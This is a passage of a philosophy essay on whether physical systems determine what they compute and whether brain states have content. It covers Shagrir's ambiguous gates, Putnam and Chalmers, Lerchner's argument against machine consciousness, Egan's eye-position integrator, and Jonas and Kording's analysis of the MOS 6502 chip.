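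The same ambiguity arises in larger circuits. To add two single binary digits, a circuit can send both to an AND gate, which gives the twos column, and to an "exclusive or" gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 and gives the ones column. Shagrir shows how to build both gates from three-range parts so that grouping the ranges the other way turns both into OR gates. The circuit then outputs 11, which is three in binary, for both 1 + 1 and 1 + 0, so under that grouping it isn't adding. Shagrir admits that such circuits might be expensive and inefficient, but his argument requires only that someone could build one.

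### Rocks and walls

Philosophers sometimes confuse this problem with a much broader one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine defined by its states and the rules for moving between them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. He thought a big enough wall would run any program.

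Shagrir illustrates Putnam's proof with a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, *P* and *Q*. We want to show that the rock runs through *PQPQPQP* between 12:00 and 12:06.

1. Record the complete physical state of the rock at each minute, and call these states *p*₀ to *p*₆. No two are the same, because something in the rock is always changing.
2. Count the rock as being in *P* whenever it is in *p*₀, *p*₂, *p*₄ or *p*₆, and in *Q* whenever it is in *p*₁, *p*₃ or *p*₅.
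3. The rock now goes from *P* to *Q* and back, exactly as the automaton should.

The proof doesn't depend on which sequence we choose, so we could get any other sequence by grouping the physical states differently. If this is enough for running a program, then a rock is already running every known method of factorising large numbers, and computer scientists have no reason to look for faster ones. Putnam and Searle were arguing against a view many philosophers held, that a thing has a mind if it runs the right program. If rocks run every program, either rocks have minds or that view is wrong.

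Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the proof relies on too weak a condition for implementation. A program includes rules for situations that may never arise. WordStar had a rule for the delete key, and a computer running it would have followed that rule if someone had pressed the key, even on an afternoon when nobody did. Putnam's grouping covers only the states that the rock went through between 12:00 and 12:06, not what would have happened if the rock had been in some other state or if the sun had warmed it even slightly more. For Chalmers, a system implements an automaton only if its causes and effects match all the automaton's rules, including those the system never uses.

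This condition is easier to meet than one might expect. Shagrir recounts that Chalmers himself proved that any object containing a clock and a dial meets it for every automaton without inputs. The clock supplies a reliable series of states, and the dial's settings supply the alternatives. Adding a memory that records every input extends the result to automata with inputs. Chalmers therefore also required the automaton's states to have parts, as a computer's memory does. Each part must correspond to a part of the physical system and change according to the rules. Very few objects are organised like that by accident. Some critics think he still needs to limit which physical states we may group together.

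Whether unused rules matter may depend on what we are trying to explain. *Counterfactuals Cannot Count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open physical system goes through the same steps as a program running on one particular input for a limited time. If a feeling depends only on what happens in a brain while the feeling lasts, it is hard to see why it should also depend on what the brain would have done with a different input. But unused rules do matter for computing. A photograph of a calculator showing 125 can't be used to add 68 and 57, because it would show 125 whatever the question was.

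Chalmers's reply does not help with the three-range device. Whatever the inputs had been, the output would have matched the AND table under one grouping of voltages and the OR table under the other. Both groupings use ordinary neighbouring voltages, and neither depends on what happened on a particular occasion. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement more than one computation at once and doesn't find this alarming. He also accepts that a rock implements some trivial automaton, perhaps with a single state. This isn't very worrying, since we can still distinguish rocks from laptops.

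### Which computation counts?

An engineer or a psychologist usually wants to know which of the computations a device implements explains what the device does. Philosophers have offered several ways to choose among them.

Joe Dewhurst thinks that a device's physical structure alone settles what it computes. On his view, the list of input and output voltages fully specifies what the three-range device computes, and whether we call it AND or OR is a separate question that depends on what its states represent. Fresco and colleagues object that a gate working between 0 and 10 volts and one working between 50 and 100 volts would then never compute the same function, and neither would an electrical gate and one that runs on water pressure. They add that some AND gates would compute the same function as some OR gates. This seems less of a problem, because the gate on the press was both, and nothing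 seemed to be missing from the account of what it did.

Dewhurst acknowledges that his view, taken to its extreme, may imply that no two systems ever compute the same thing, because no two are physically identical. Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes a less demanding version. He replaces the three voltage ranges with the letters A, B and C and keeps only the pattern, in which two As give A, two Cs give C and any other pair gives B. A hydraulic device with three pressure ranges could then compute the same function as Shagrir's electrical one. But a device with two ranges could never compute the same function as a device with three. Coelho Mollo accepts this, because a device with three states can do more.

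Shagrir answers with the example of a batch of sensors that all do their job by implementing the same automaton. Someone later discovers that a few of them have an extra stable state, so they also implement a second automaton that nobody uses. Shagrir thinks we would still say that all the sensors compute the same thing. An engineer would surely say so. Similarly, when scientists say that part of the visual system finds edges by computing a certain function, they don't withdraw the explanation when they learn that the cells have more distinct states than the function needs.

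Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside the device must pick out the relevant computation, but denies that it has to be content. In his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule. To tell what it computes, we may have to look at its "wide" function, meaning how it interacts with its surroundings. A desktop computer's surroundings might include the keyboard and display, and a brain's might include the sense organs and muscles. Suppose the three-range device controls a robot's arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is medium or low. Since medium and low outputs have the same effect on the arm, the device is an AND gate.

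But the arm may have three states too. Shagrir imagines that on closer inspection a medium output moves it a little. If any movement counts, the device is an OR gate, and if only a large movement counts, it is an AND gate. We could look beyond the arm and ask which movements reach an apple, but a small movement may reach small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown where this stops, not that he has proved it goes on for ever. Piccinini can appeal to more than movements, because he holds that the functions of artefacts depend on the goals of their designers and users. If a grower built the arm to pick only large apples, reaching a small one is not its function. But then the grower's purpose determines which gate the device is, and describing the arm in more detail would not have revealed that purpose.

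Shagrir's own answer is that content helps to fix the computation. Suppose the device sorts fruit, and that medium and high outputs both represent oranges while a low output represents apples. Medium and high then belong together, and the device computes OR. If medium represented apples instead, it would compute AND. It doesn't matter what the contents are, as long as we know which physical states share one. Replacing apples and oranges with red and green would leave the computation as it was. (Shagrir differs here from Frances Egan, who thinks that a computing device keeps the same mathematical content in every setting.)

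So it seems we cannot use content of this kind to tell whether the two-range gate is AND or OR. Exchanging 1 and 0 changes what the high and low voltages mean but leaves them in separate groups. On Shagrir's account, an engineer who uses the gate as AND and one who uses it as OR may be using it for the same computation.

To show that content matters more than wide function, Shagrir connects the fruit sorter to an arm that moves only for a high output. The contents group medium with high, which gives OR, but the arm groups medium with low, which gives AND. Shagrir says that we have to cite OR to explain how the device sorts fruit. That seems right, but we have to cite AND to explain when the arm moves. Cummins allowed a factory worker to have a separate function in making each of two products, and we could similarly say that the device computes OR in sorting and AND in moving the arm. Shagrir's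 example shows that content sometimes picks out the computation that explains what a device does, but it is weaker evidence that every computation depends on content.

An appeal to content also raises the question of where the content comes from. Shagrir allows that a laptop's states may get their content from its designers and users, while a brain's states may get theirs from the information they carry or from selected functions. His view therefore supports the dependence claim without requiring the interpreter claim. Coelho Mollo distinguishes users from observers. A laptop's function depends on the people who make and use it, but someone who only studies it can't decide what that function is. If a factory builds the three-range device to sort fruit, an observer can't change its function by choosing a different table.

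Fresco and colleagues don't think the ambiguity needs to be removed. They speculate that brains make use of it. A group of nerve cells whose activity fits several functions could use different functions for different tasks without any rewiring, which would let the brain use its cells more efficiently.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the same kind of ambiguity to argue that no computer will become conscious by running a program. He is arguing against computational functionalism, the view that the right pattern of causes and effects produces experience whatever a thing is made of. Lerchner states that the paper does not reflect his employer's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

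Lerchner starts from the standard account of implementation, in which a mapping *f* links physical states to abstract ones. Suppose the physical state *p* leads to *p*′, and the program moves from *A* to *A*′. The system implements the program when *f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′. Lerchner asks where *f* and *A* come from.

1. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, and nothing in physics sorts them into a finite set of symbols.
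2. To treat a range of voltages as the symbol "1", somebody has to link it to a concept.
3. Concepts come from experience, because an agent forms the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common.
4. So a physical process is a computation only because a conscious agent, whom he calls a mapmaker, describes it as one.
5. So computation cannot be what produces consciousness, because it already depends on it.

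His example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read them, the voltages are a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Similarly, he thinks an analogue clock is only moving metal until a mapmaker links the angles of its hands to the hours.

Lerchner anticipates the objection that transistors sort voltages by settling into stable states. He accepts that this sorting, which he calls discretisation, is physical, but he thinks physics can't supply "alphabetisation", the assignment of those states to a set of symbols. In his view, making the computer more complex or attaching cameras and motors wouldn't change this, because the program would still work only on numbers whose meaning somebody else assigned. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. He doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but he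 thinks a conscious machine would be conscious because of its physical make-up, not its program.

The voltage example is a good reason to deny that a machine's physical properties alone give its states a particular meaning, but a much weaker reason to deny that the machine has computational structure of its own. Even if nobody were left to read it, the three-range device would give a medium output for one high and one low input, and both groupings would still fit. Someone assigning values to the ranges can choose between AND and OR, but could not make the device an "exclusive or" gate while grouping only neighbouring ranges and reading inputs and outputs in the same way.

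Lerchner's account of mapmakers also weakens his first step. To avoid suggesting that a little reader sits inside the brain, he says that an organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without anybody choosing where to divide it. If so, physical processes can do the sorting, at least in organisms. He would reply that organisms are different because they have experiences. But his disagreement with the functionalists is about whether a machine that sorted its states in a similar way could have experiences too.

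### Structure without labels

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, concede that labels depend on observers and that nobody could make a machine conscious by calling one of its voltages "pain". But they argue that Lerchner and earlier critics confuse interpreting a computation with implementing one. In a transistor, the label "1" is a convention, and engineers choose the threshold between high and low voltage. Once they have chosen it, whether a voltage opens the gate and drives the next transistor depends on the device, not on the label.

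They separate three kinds of choice in a computational description. The choice of labels is arbitrary. A theory guides the choice of which variables to study and how to divide them up, and an experiment can show that choice to be mistaken. They think the system's own dynamics can settle the choice of grain, or how finely to distinguish the system's states. They argue that if consciousness depends on computation, it must depend on structure that stays the same when we change the labels and that shows up in how the system responds when we intervene on it. They compare this structure to the angles of a triangle, which don't change when we rotate the axes of the graph.

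By this test, the difference between AND and OR in the two-range gate could not matter to consciousness, because it disappears when we swap the labels. For the three-range device, we can consider effective information, one measure that Ma and Kanai mention for choosing a grain. It scores a description by how well we can distinguish the results of different interventions on the system. For a device with no randomness, when we try every combination of inputs equally often, the score is −Σ*p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the proportion of cases that give each output.

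- With three ranges, one case in nine gives a high output, one gives a low output and seven give a medium output, so the score is about 0.99 bits.
- As an AND gate, the device gives 1 in one case out of four, so the score is about 0.81 bits.
- As an OR gate, it gives 0 in one case out of four, so the score is again about 0.81 bits.

The description with three ranges, which is Coelho Mollo's pattern of As, Bs and Cs, scores best on the measure, but the measure can't determine whether the device computes AND or OR. This result supports Ma and Kanai against Lerchner, since it doesn't depend on what anyone calls the ranges. But it also means the structure we find this way need not be the computation an engineer built the device to perform. Ma and Kanai don't claim that such structure is enough for consciousness, or that any existing machine has it.

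Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with Lerchner but deny that his main ideas are new. They trace these ideas to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in the 1930s that a map is not the territory, and to Searle, who pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Searle had also rejected the suggestion that putting the program in a robot would give it understanding, because a camera would only give the program more symbols. Bishop had already addressed the question in the 2002 paper on counterfactuals.

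Bishop and Nasuto also argue that mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's have the same problem. They say that somebody still has to choose which states to distinguish, where the system ends and how to map it onto a computation, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices. The three-range device illustrates this. But Ma and Kanai can reply that scientists in every field make such choices. Physiologists can describe the heart as a pump or as a gland that releases hormones, but choosing a description doesn't create the pumping or the hormones. If the physical facts fit two descriptions, both may be true.

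Bishop and Nasuto make another complaint that is harder to answer. They say that finding a computation in a physical mechanism does not give its states any significance of their own, or any standard of right and wrong. Suppose an ageing part makes the three-range device put out 6.5 volts, which is in none of its ranges. As with Polanyi's burst boiler, the physics alone doesn't make this a mistake. Piccinini can call it a mistake because the device's makers or users needed something else from it. Bishop and Nasuto look for the standard in metabolism, because an organism, unlike a circuit, has to maintain itself.

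## Does a brain state have content apart from the scientist's description?

Neuroscientists often write that one group of nerve cells represents an edge and another represents the animal's location. If the voltages in a chip don't determine whether it is an AND gate, what makes a cell's firing about an edge? The philosopher Frances Egan thinks nothing in the brain does this by itself. On her view, a theory in neuroscience specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and why computing it helps the animal in its normal surroundings. Talk of what the mechanism's states are about is a "gloss", an informal description that connects the theory with the ability it is meant to explain.

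Egan calls this a deflationary account. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she denies that any special relation has to hold between a mental state and the thing it is about. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people attribute content for practical reasons. In her view, only the content belongs to the gloss, and the states themselves are real. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she compares the vehicles, the states that carry content, to genes, which are real and which biologists pick out by what they do.

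### Holding the eyes still

Her most detailed example, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), is the circuit that keeps our eyes still between movements. People can hold their eyes at any angle for 20 seconds or more in complete darkness, when they can't see whether their eyes have drifted. The brain seems to do this by remembering where it has put them. To move the eye, it sends a short burst of activity that specifies a velocity. To keep the eye in its new position, the muscles need a steady signal. A circuit in the brainstem produces the steady signal by adding up the velocity over time, which is what mathematicians call integration:

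*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) + ∫₀ᵗ *v*(*s*) d*s*

Here *v* is the velocity signal and *x* is the value the circuit stores. If the eye starts straight ahead, a 40-millisecond signal for 250 degrees a second to the right raises *x* from 0 to 10. A 40-millisecond signal for 100 degrees a second to the left then lowers it to 6. Between movements *v* is zero, so *x* stays the same.

A nerve cell on its own would lose this value in a fraction of a second. In the circuit, the cells excite one another, and *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* explains that this feedback offsets the natural decay. A simple model is *x′* = *v* − *ax*, with *a* = (1 − *w*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the time a lone cell takes to lose most of its activity and *w* is the strength of the feedback. If *τ* is 0.1 seconds and *w* is exactly 1, nothing leaks away and the circuit integrates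 perfectly. If *w* is 0.995, a stored value of 10 falls to about 7.8 in five seconds and the eye drifts back towards the centre. If *w* is 1.005, the value grows to about 12.8 and the eye drifts outwards. Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, call these faults "leaky" and "unstable", and note that experimenters can produce either by controlling an animal's visual feedback.

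In the model that Egan uses, from Seung's *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), the stored value is a pattern of activity across the whole network. The patterns that can persist form a line, with one point for each eye position. A burst of input pushes the network off the line, and it settles at a new point.

Egan uses this to argue against mechanists such as David Kaplan, who holds that a mathematical model explains something only to the extent that its variables correspond to components of the mechanism and what they do. The variable *x* corresponds to no component, because a whole network is not one of its own parts. But calling the circuit an integrator explains well how the eyes stay still, and the explanation was useful before anybody had found the circuit. According to *The performance of mind*, researchers worked out from recordings of the nerve cells that drive the eye muscles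 that some network had to be integrating velocity, then took about two more decades to locate it.

Mechanists can answer that feedback between cells is the kind of organisation they look for. Egan accepts that the circuit works through the interaction of its parts, but she objects to matching variables with parts one by one. A mechanist could give up that matching without giving up much else.

### The same circuit in another place

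Nothing in the equation makes *x* a number of degrees or connects it with eyes. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* mentions that integrators are common in the brain. One turns head velocity into head direction, and cells involved in decisions behave like integrators of evidence. If a surgeon could move the eye circuit into the head-direction system and connect it properly, the same burst would still raise *x* from 0 to 10, but we would say that the circuit represented a turn of the head. If the circuit were connected to a car's speedometer, it would represent the distance travelled.

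In *How to think about mental content* (2013), Egan argues that the filter in Marr's theory of vision, which computes how sharply brightness changes across an image, would compute the same function if it were part of the auditory system. She calls the numbers going in and out its mathematical content, and the filter would not be the same computational device without it. What those numbers represent in the world, such as edges or sounds, is its cognitive content, which can change while the device stays the same.

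The mathematics alone doesn't explain why integrating velocity keeps an eye still. In *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018), Egan therefore includes in the theory an "ecological component", made up of facts about the mechanism's normal surroundings, alongside the function, the algorithm and the structures and processes that carry it out. For the eye circuit, these facts would include that the bursts are normally proportional to the eye's velocity, and that a steady signal of a certain strength makes the muscles hold the eye at a certain angle. Given these facts, we can predict that the eye will stay where it is without saying that anything represents anything.

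The gloss makes the explanation easier to follow. We began by asking how the brain remembers where the eyes are pointing, and "the circuit represents eye position" shows that the equation answers that question. The gloss also lets us call some runs of the mechanism accurate and others mistaken. Egan thinks that the best gloss depends partly on the audience. She imagines a visual mechanism on Earth whose states vary with the edges of objects. A physical duplicate exists on a planet where light behaves differently, and its states vary with shadows. Both mechanisms help their owners see what is around them. A textbook for both planets could correctly say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", which covers edges and shadows, but readers on Earth would find this tiresome and would have to translate the term back into edges.

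She treats the frog's signal the same way. A biologist should say "fly" when explaining the frog's place in the pond, and "small, dark, moving thing" when explaining how its eye works.

The eye circuit can also be described in two ways without changing the equation. Seung describes *x* as a memory of where the eye is, while *Lyapunov theory* describes it as a command for where the eye should be. Normally the two positions agree. But if a muscle has weakened, a signal of 10 may turn the eye by only 6 degrees. Depending on the description, the signal is then either a false memory or a command that the muscle has failed to carry out.

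### Where the mathematical standard comes from

With a weak muscle, the eye ends up in the wrong place even though the circuit adds up the velocities correctly. With a leaky circuit, the sum itself is wrong, although the muscle responds correctly. Egan's distinction between two kinds of content separates these faults. Like Polanyi, she argues that even the error in the sum doesn't appear in a purely physical description. If somebody drinks too much and their hand overshoots a cup, we have to map the brain's states to the function it was supposed to compute before we can say that it miscalculated the distance.

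This supports the standard claim, but it doesn't explain why that function is the right one to map to. A leaky circuit perfectly computes a different function, as does the adding machine without its carrying part. Healthy circuits probably leak a little too. In one model in *Optogenetic perturbations*, the stored value drifts steadily back towards the centre. We choose perfect integration as the standard because the task requires the eye to stay still. So the mathematical content is less independent of the mechanism's use than it first seems.

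*Troubles with mathematical contents* questions the mathematical half of the account on other grounds, arguing that such contents fail tests that philosophers normally apply to any theory of content. Egan replies in the précis that there is little point in asking whether brain states *really* represent particular numbers. We use numbers to describe how the causes are organised, much as we do when we say that a room is at 20 degrees.

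Egan's division between theory and gloss also requires that we can identify the computation without mentioning what it is about. Shagrir, whose three-range device could be either an AND gate or an OR gate, challenges this in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. If cognitive content helps to determine which function a device computes, and cognitive content is only a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, find a similar problem in experiments. To find a vehicle, experimenters look for activity that varies with something they take to be its content, such as a feature of a picture. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the feature is an objective fact that helps to determine the content but is not itself the content. Her reply is fair for the eye circuit, because researchers can measure the angle of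 an eye and the firing of a cell, and find that they are correlated, before deciding whether the firing is a memory or a command.

### Does content explain success?

Realists about representation think content does more than make a theory easier to read. Nicholas Shea gives the most developed argument for this in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018).

1. The system has a task. It produces some outcome reliably in varied circumstances, and it does so because evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to its own survival has stabilised that outcome.
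2. Its internal states stand in a useful relation to the world. They may correlate with conditions outside, or their arrangement may match the arrangement of things outside, as on a map.
3. The system carries out the task by processing those states in a way that makes use of the relation.

Shea argues that when all three hold, accurate representation explains why the system succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. Content is then part of the explanation, no matter who gives it. His account is related to teleosemantics, but he pays more attention to the system's internal workings.

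The weak eye muscle is a good example for his view. The brain uses its eye signals both to move the eyes and to keep track of where they are pointing, which it needs to work out where things are. A person with a newly weakened muscle who looks at a cup with that eye tends to reach too far in the direction that the muscle pulls. The obvious explanation is that their brain represents the eye as being at 10 degrees when it is at 6, and so misjudges where the cup is. If they reached correctly with the other eye, we would explain that by saying the brain represented that eye's position correctly.

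Egan can explain the same events without the word "represents". The stored value is 10, the eye is at 6, and the arm moves in a way that would reach the cup if the eye were at 10. This account leaves out no cause, but it includes the eye position that would have made the movement succeed, which is very close to what Shea means by content. Egan and Shea seem to agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about where the standard of success comes from. For Egan, success is whatever the scientist set out to explain, such as reaching for objects. For Shea, reaching is the system's task because of how evolution and learning have shaped it. If Shea is right about tasks, the brain's error about the eye's position was a fact about the person, and not only about our interests.

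Shea's case is weaker when several contents would explain the same success. As Orlandi notes in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), Shea thinks the toad's signal represents a nutritious flying object, while Neander thinks it represents something moving and wormlike. Egan thinks neither is strictly correct. Orlandi replies that being unable to say exactly what the toad's cells represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that our interests decide what they represent. This seems right, since surveyors don't create a mountain just because we can't say where it ends.

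Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same state could have had another content. Part of their dispute is whether the filter in the eye and its twin in the ear are in the same kind of state. Orlandi compares the case to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where. But as with Dennett's coin detector, people decide which job the instrument does, so the example doesn't show that a state can have content without an interpreter.

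Some of Egan's other critics want to keep cognitive content in the theory at least sometimes. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that such content is explanatory in some areas of research and offers principles for identifying those areas. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts her distinction between two kinds of content but thinks that the relation between them shows how a perceiver is connected to its surroundings. Enactivists, who explain thinking by an organism's active engagement with its environment, draw the opposite conclusion. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if content is only a convenient label, we have reason to conclude that some thinking has no content at all.

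### Ramsey and the steam engine

William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) argues that an internal state should be called a representation only if its job is recognisably like that of a map or a sentence. The current in a lamp's wire reliably varies with the position of the light switch, but we can explain the lamp well by treating the wire as just a link in a causal chain. Ramsey thinks many of the "representations" in theories of the brain are causal relays of this kind.

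He also wants a theory of representation to explain how content matters to what a state does. Egan rejects this because content is abstract and so can't cause anything. She thinks we choose a content because it picks out an important part of the causes already at work. Ramsey would say she has explained representation away. She accepts that "representation" eventually drops out of the theory, and compares this with biochemistry, which explains living things without mentioning a vital force.

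The best-known test case is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. The engine then slows down and the arms sink. When the spindle turns steadily, the angle *φ* between an arm and the vertical satisfies cos *φ* = *g*/(*Lω*²), where *L* is the length of the arm and *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 62 degrees at 80.

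Tim van Gelder brought the governor into the discussion in 1995 as a model of how something could control its behaviour without representations. The arms and the engine affect each other continuously, and no part of the device measures the speed, stores the result and then works out what to do. Egan lists Ramsey and Lawrence Shapiro among those who also deny that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, while Bechtel and Anthony Chemero think that it does. The angle clearly passes Bechtel's test for biological clocks, since it carries information about the speed and the valve responds to the angle.

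If we call the angle a representation, we can describe some faults as misrepresentations of speed. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, the arms would reach 34 degrees at only about 24 turns a minute, so the governor would hold an engine set for 60 turns a minute at that lower speed. But the formula already explains what would happen, and the only other fact we need is that somebody wanted 60 turns a minute. The term "representation" suits the eye circuit better, because the circuit keeps a value after the burst that produced it has ended, and other parts of the brain can use that value for several purposes.

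Ramsey's test can seem too generous. He describes a toy car that steers through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove of the same shape. He counts the groove as a representation, since the car uses its shape as a stand-in for the shape of the tunnel. The psychologist François Tonneau objected that a key would then represent a lock. Egan thinks such cases tell us very little. She is offering an account of the role representation plays in explanations of perception, movement and thought, rather than a general theory of representation, so she doesn't need to decide whether anything in a steam engine counts as one.

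### What scientists mean by the word

Egan wants her account to fit what neuroscientists do, so it matters how they use the word "representation". Favela and Machery (2022), in *The Untenable Status Quo*, surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from several countries. They registered their plan in advance and presented four experimental scenarios online. Participants read short descriptions of how a brain responds to something and rated ways of describing the response, including that it "represents", "is about" or "identifies" the thing.

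*Commentary on Favela and Machery* reports that many answers clustered around "neither agree nor disagree". The disciplines mostly differed little, but the psychologists and neuroscientists were less willing to say that brain activity could be in error. Favela and Machery concluded that researchers use the concept of representation in unclear and confused ways.

The answers could also reflect a lack of information rather than confusion. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), a commentary on the published study, stresses that participants saw only short descriptions. Someone who thinks that a state represents a thing only if the rest of the brain uses it in the right way couldn't tell whether cells represent a face just from reading that they fire when one appears. "Neither agree nor disagree" would then be a sensible answer.

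*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compared how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", and found that they stress four different features of an internal state. The eye circuit has all four features.

| Feature | What it requires | In the eye circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state varies with something | Activity varies with the eye's position |
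| Usefulness | The information matters to the system's goals | The brain needs it to keep the gaze steady |
| Usable format | Other parts could extract it easily | Muscles can respond to a steady signal |
| Actual use | The state affects what the system does | The signal holds the eye in place |

A state can have one feature without the others. The retina's output contains the information that a cat is in the garden, but in a form that needs much more processing. A rat's brain may hold easily readable details about the texture of a maze's walls that don't help it find the cheese.

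Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "represent" into three levels. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. Many computer scientists are content with this use because it lets them study the mathematics of a network's internal states without arguing about the word. At the second level, the information must also be useful or in a usable format. Neuroscientists often test for this by checking whether a simple weighted sum of the cells' activity reveals, for example, what kind of object an animal is looking at. At the third level, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research.

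At the first level, a state cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that swap left and right, who reaches for things on the wrong side. Their visual system carries as much information as before, because each pattern still corresponds to one arrangement of objects. Likewise, if the weak eye muscle means that 10 now always corresponds to 6 degrees, the signal carries as much information about the eye's position as before, but the person still reaches too far. A scientist who uses "represents" in this sense and one who uses it for states that can be wrong may therefore seem to disagree about the eye circuit when they are answering different questions. For this reason, *What are we talking about?* proposes more specific terms, which researchers could adopt without first agreeing that representations exist.

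Surveys can show whether a philosopher has described scientific practice correctly. If neuroscientists seldom say that brain activity is in error, that counts against any philosopher who claims that neuroscientists all have a rich notion of representation in mind. The implication for Egan is less clear, since scientists who never mention error might be leaving out the gloss or might not need one. Using the word "representation" loosely is also risky. In a discussion that Middlebrooks (2025) published, Egan worried that people would conclude from talk of representations that science has made a lot of progress in understanding the mind.

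But a survey can't tell us whether a brain state has content. Biologists disagree about how to define a species, yet that is no reason to doubt that tigers exist. If every neuroscientist stopped using the word "representation", a person with a weak eye muscle would still reach past the cup. We would still have to decide whether the best explanation of that reach includes their brain getting something wrong.

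## Can researchers work out a function by studying the parts alone?

Neuroscientists who conclude that a circuit stores the position of the eyes can't look up the answer, so it is hard to know how good their methods are. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the same methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring to produce a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

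### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The chip has 3,510 transistors, tiny electronic switches. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could read the voltage on every wire at every moment and remove any transistor they liked. No neuroscientist has this kind of access to a brain. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so the experiments covered only the start of each one.

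The researchers removed one transistor at a time and checked which of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and in some cases only Donkey Kong. Someone who found the same pattern in a brain might well conclude that some cells were specific to Donkey Kong.

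This would be a mistake, because the transistors do simple jobs that have nothing to do with any particular game. One of them may belong to an adder, for example. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain sum while it starts up, removing that transistor will stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running, but it might also stop hundreds of programs that nobody tried. On Cummins's account, the transistor does have a causal role in starting the game. But that explanation leaves out the gate, the adder and the instruction that connect the transistor to the game, which an engineer would mention.

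The same chip ran all three games. The program that made one of them Donkey Kong came on a separate cartridge, so nobody could have found the game by studying the transistors, however good their methods.

The other analyses found plenty of patterns, many of them very like the ones that neuroscientists find in brains.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
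| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "prefer" certain brightnesses | The examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Compare the switching of 64 transistors | Most pairs look almost unrelated, but the group as a whole does not | The interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity in each region | Each region has its own rhythms, like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products |
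| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) has no effect on the registers (small stores for numbers) | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Summarise all the activity with six signals | One signal follows the chip's clock and another follows its switching between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

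Some of these results are true, such as the one about the chip's clock. But a student who had only this table would not know that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one.

### Would better experiments do?

One could object that the test was unfair because starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so removing a part has confusing effects. If the experimenters had made the chip repeat a single sum, the transistors whose removal spoiled the answer would mostly have been the ones involved in adding. Jonas and Kording agree that this would have been more informative, but they doubt that neuroscientists can do the same, because even a simple task for an animal involves attention, perception and movement. They also accept that some of their methods were crude. For instance, the six-signal summary could detect only linear relations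 and did not account for how the chip's functions are nested inside one another.

The researchers are more hopeful about guessing the structure first and then testing the guess. Someone who suspects that a region of the chip is an adder can feed it pairs of numbers and check the output. This seems right, but here the suspicion would come from knowing about binary arithmetic and what people use computers for. Polanyi said that an exact map of a machine is useless until we guess the machine's purpose. The chip supports a weaker version of this, since the researchers had a perfect map and learned little from it with their standard methods. The organisation is still present in the silicon, and an engineer can trace the adder gate by gate (leaving aside whether a given gate is really AND or OR).

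We should also be careful about applying the result to brains, which are noisier than chips, have many kinds of cell and can often work around damage. Jonas and Kording mention these differences. They mainly recommend that neuroscientists try new methods on a processor first, since a method that can't explain a system of 3,510 switches is unlikely to do better with a brain.

### Adding on a circle

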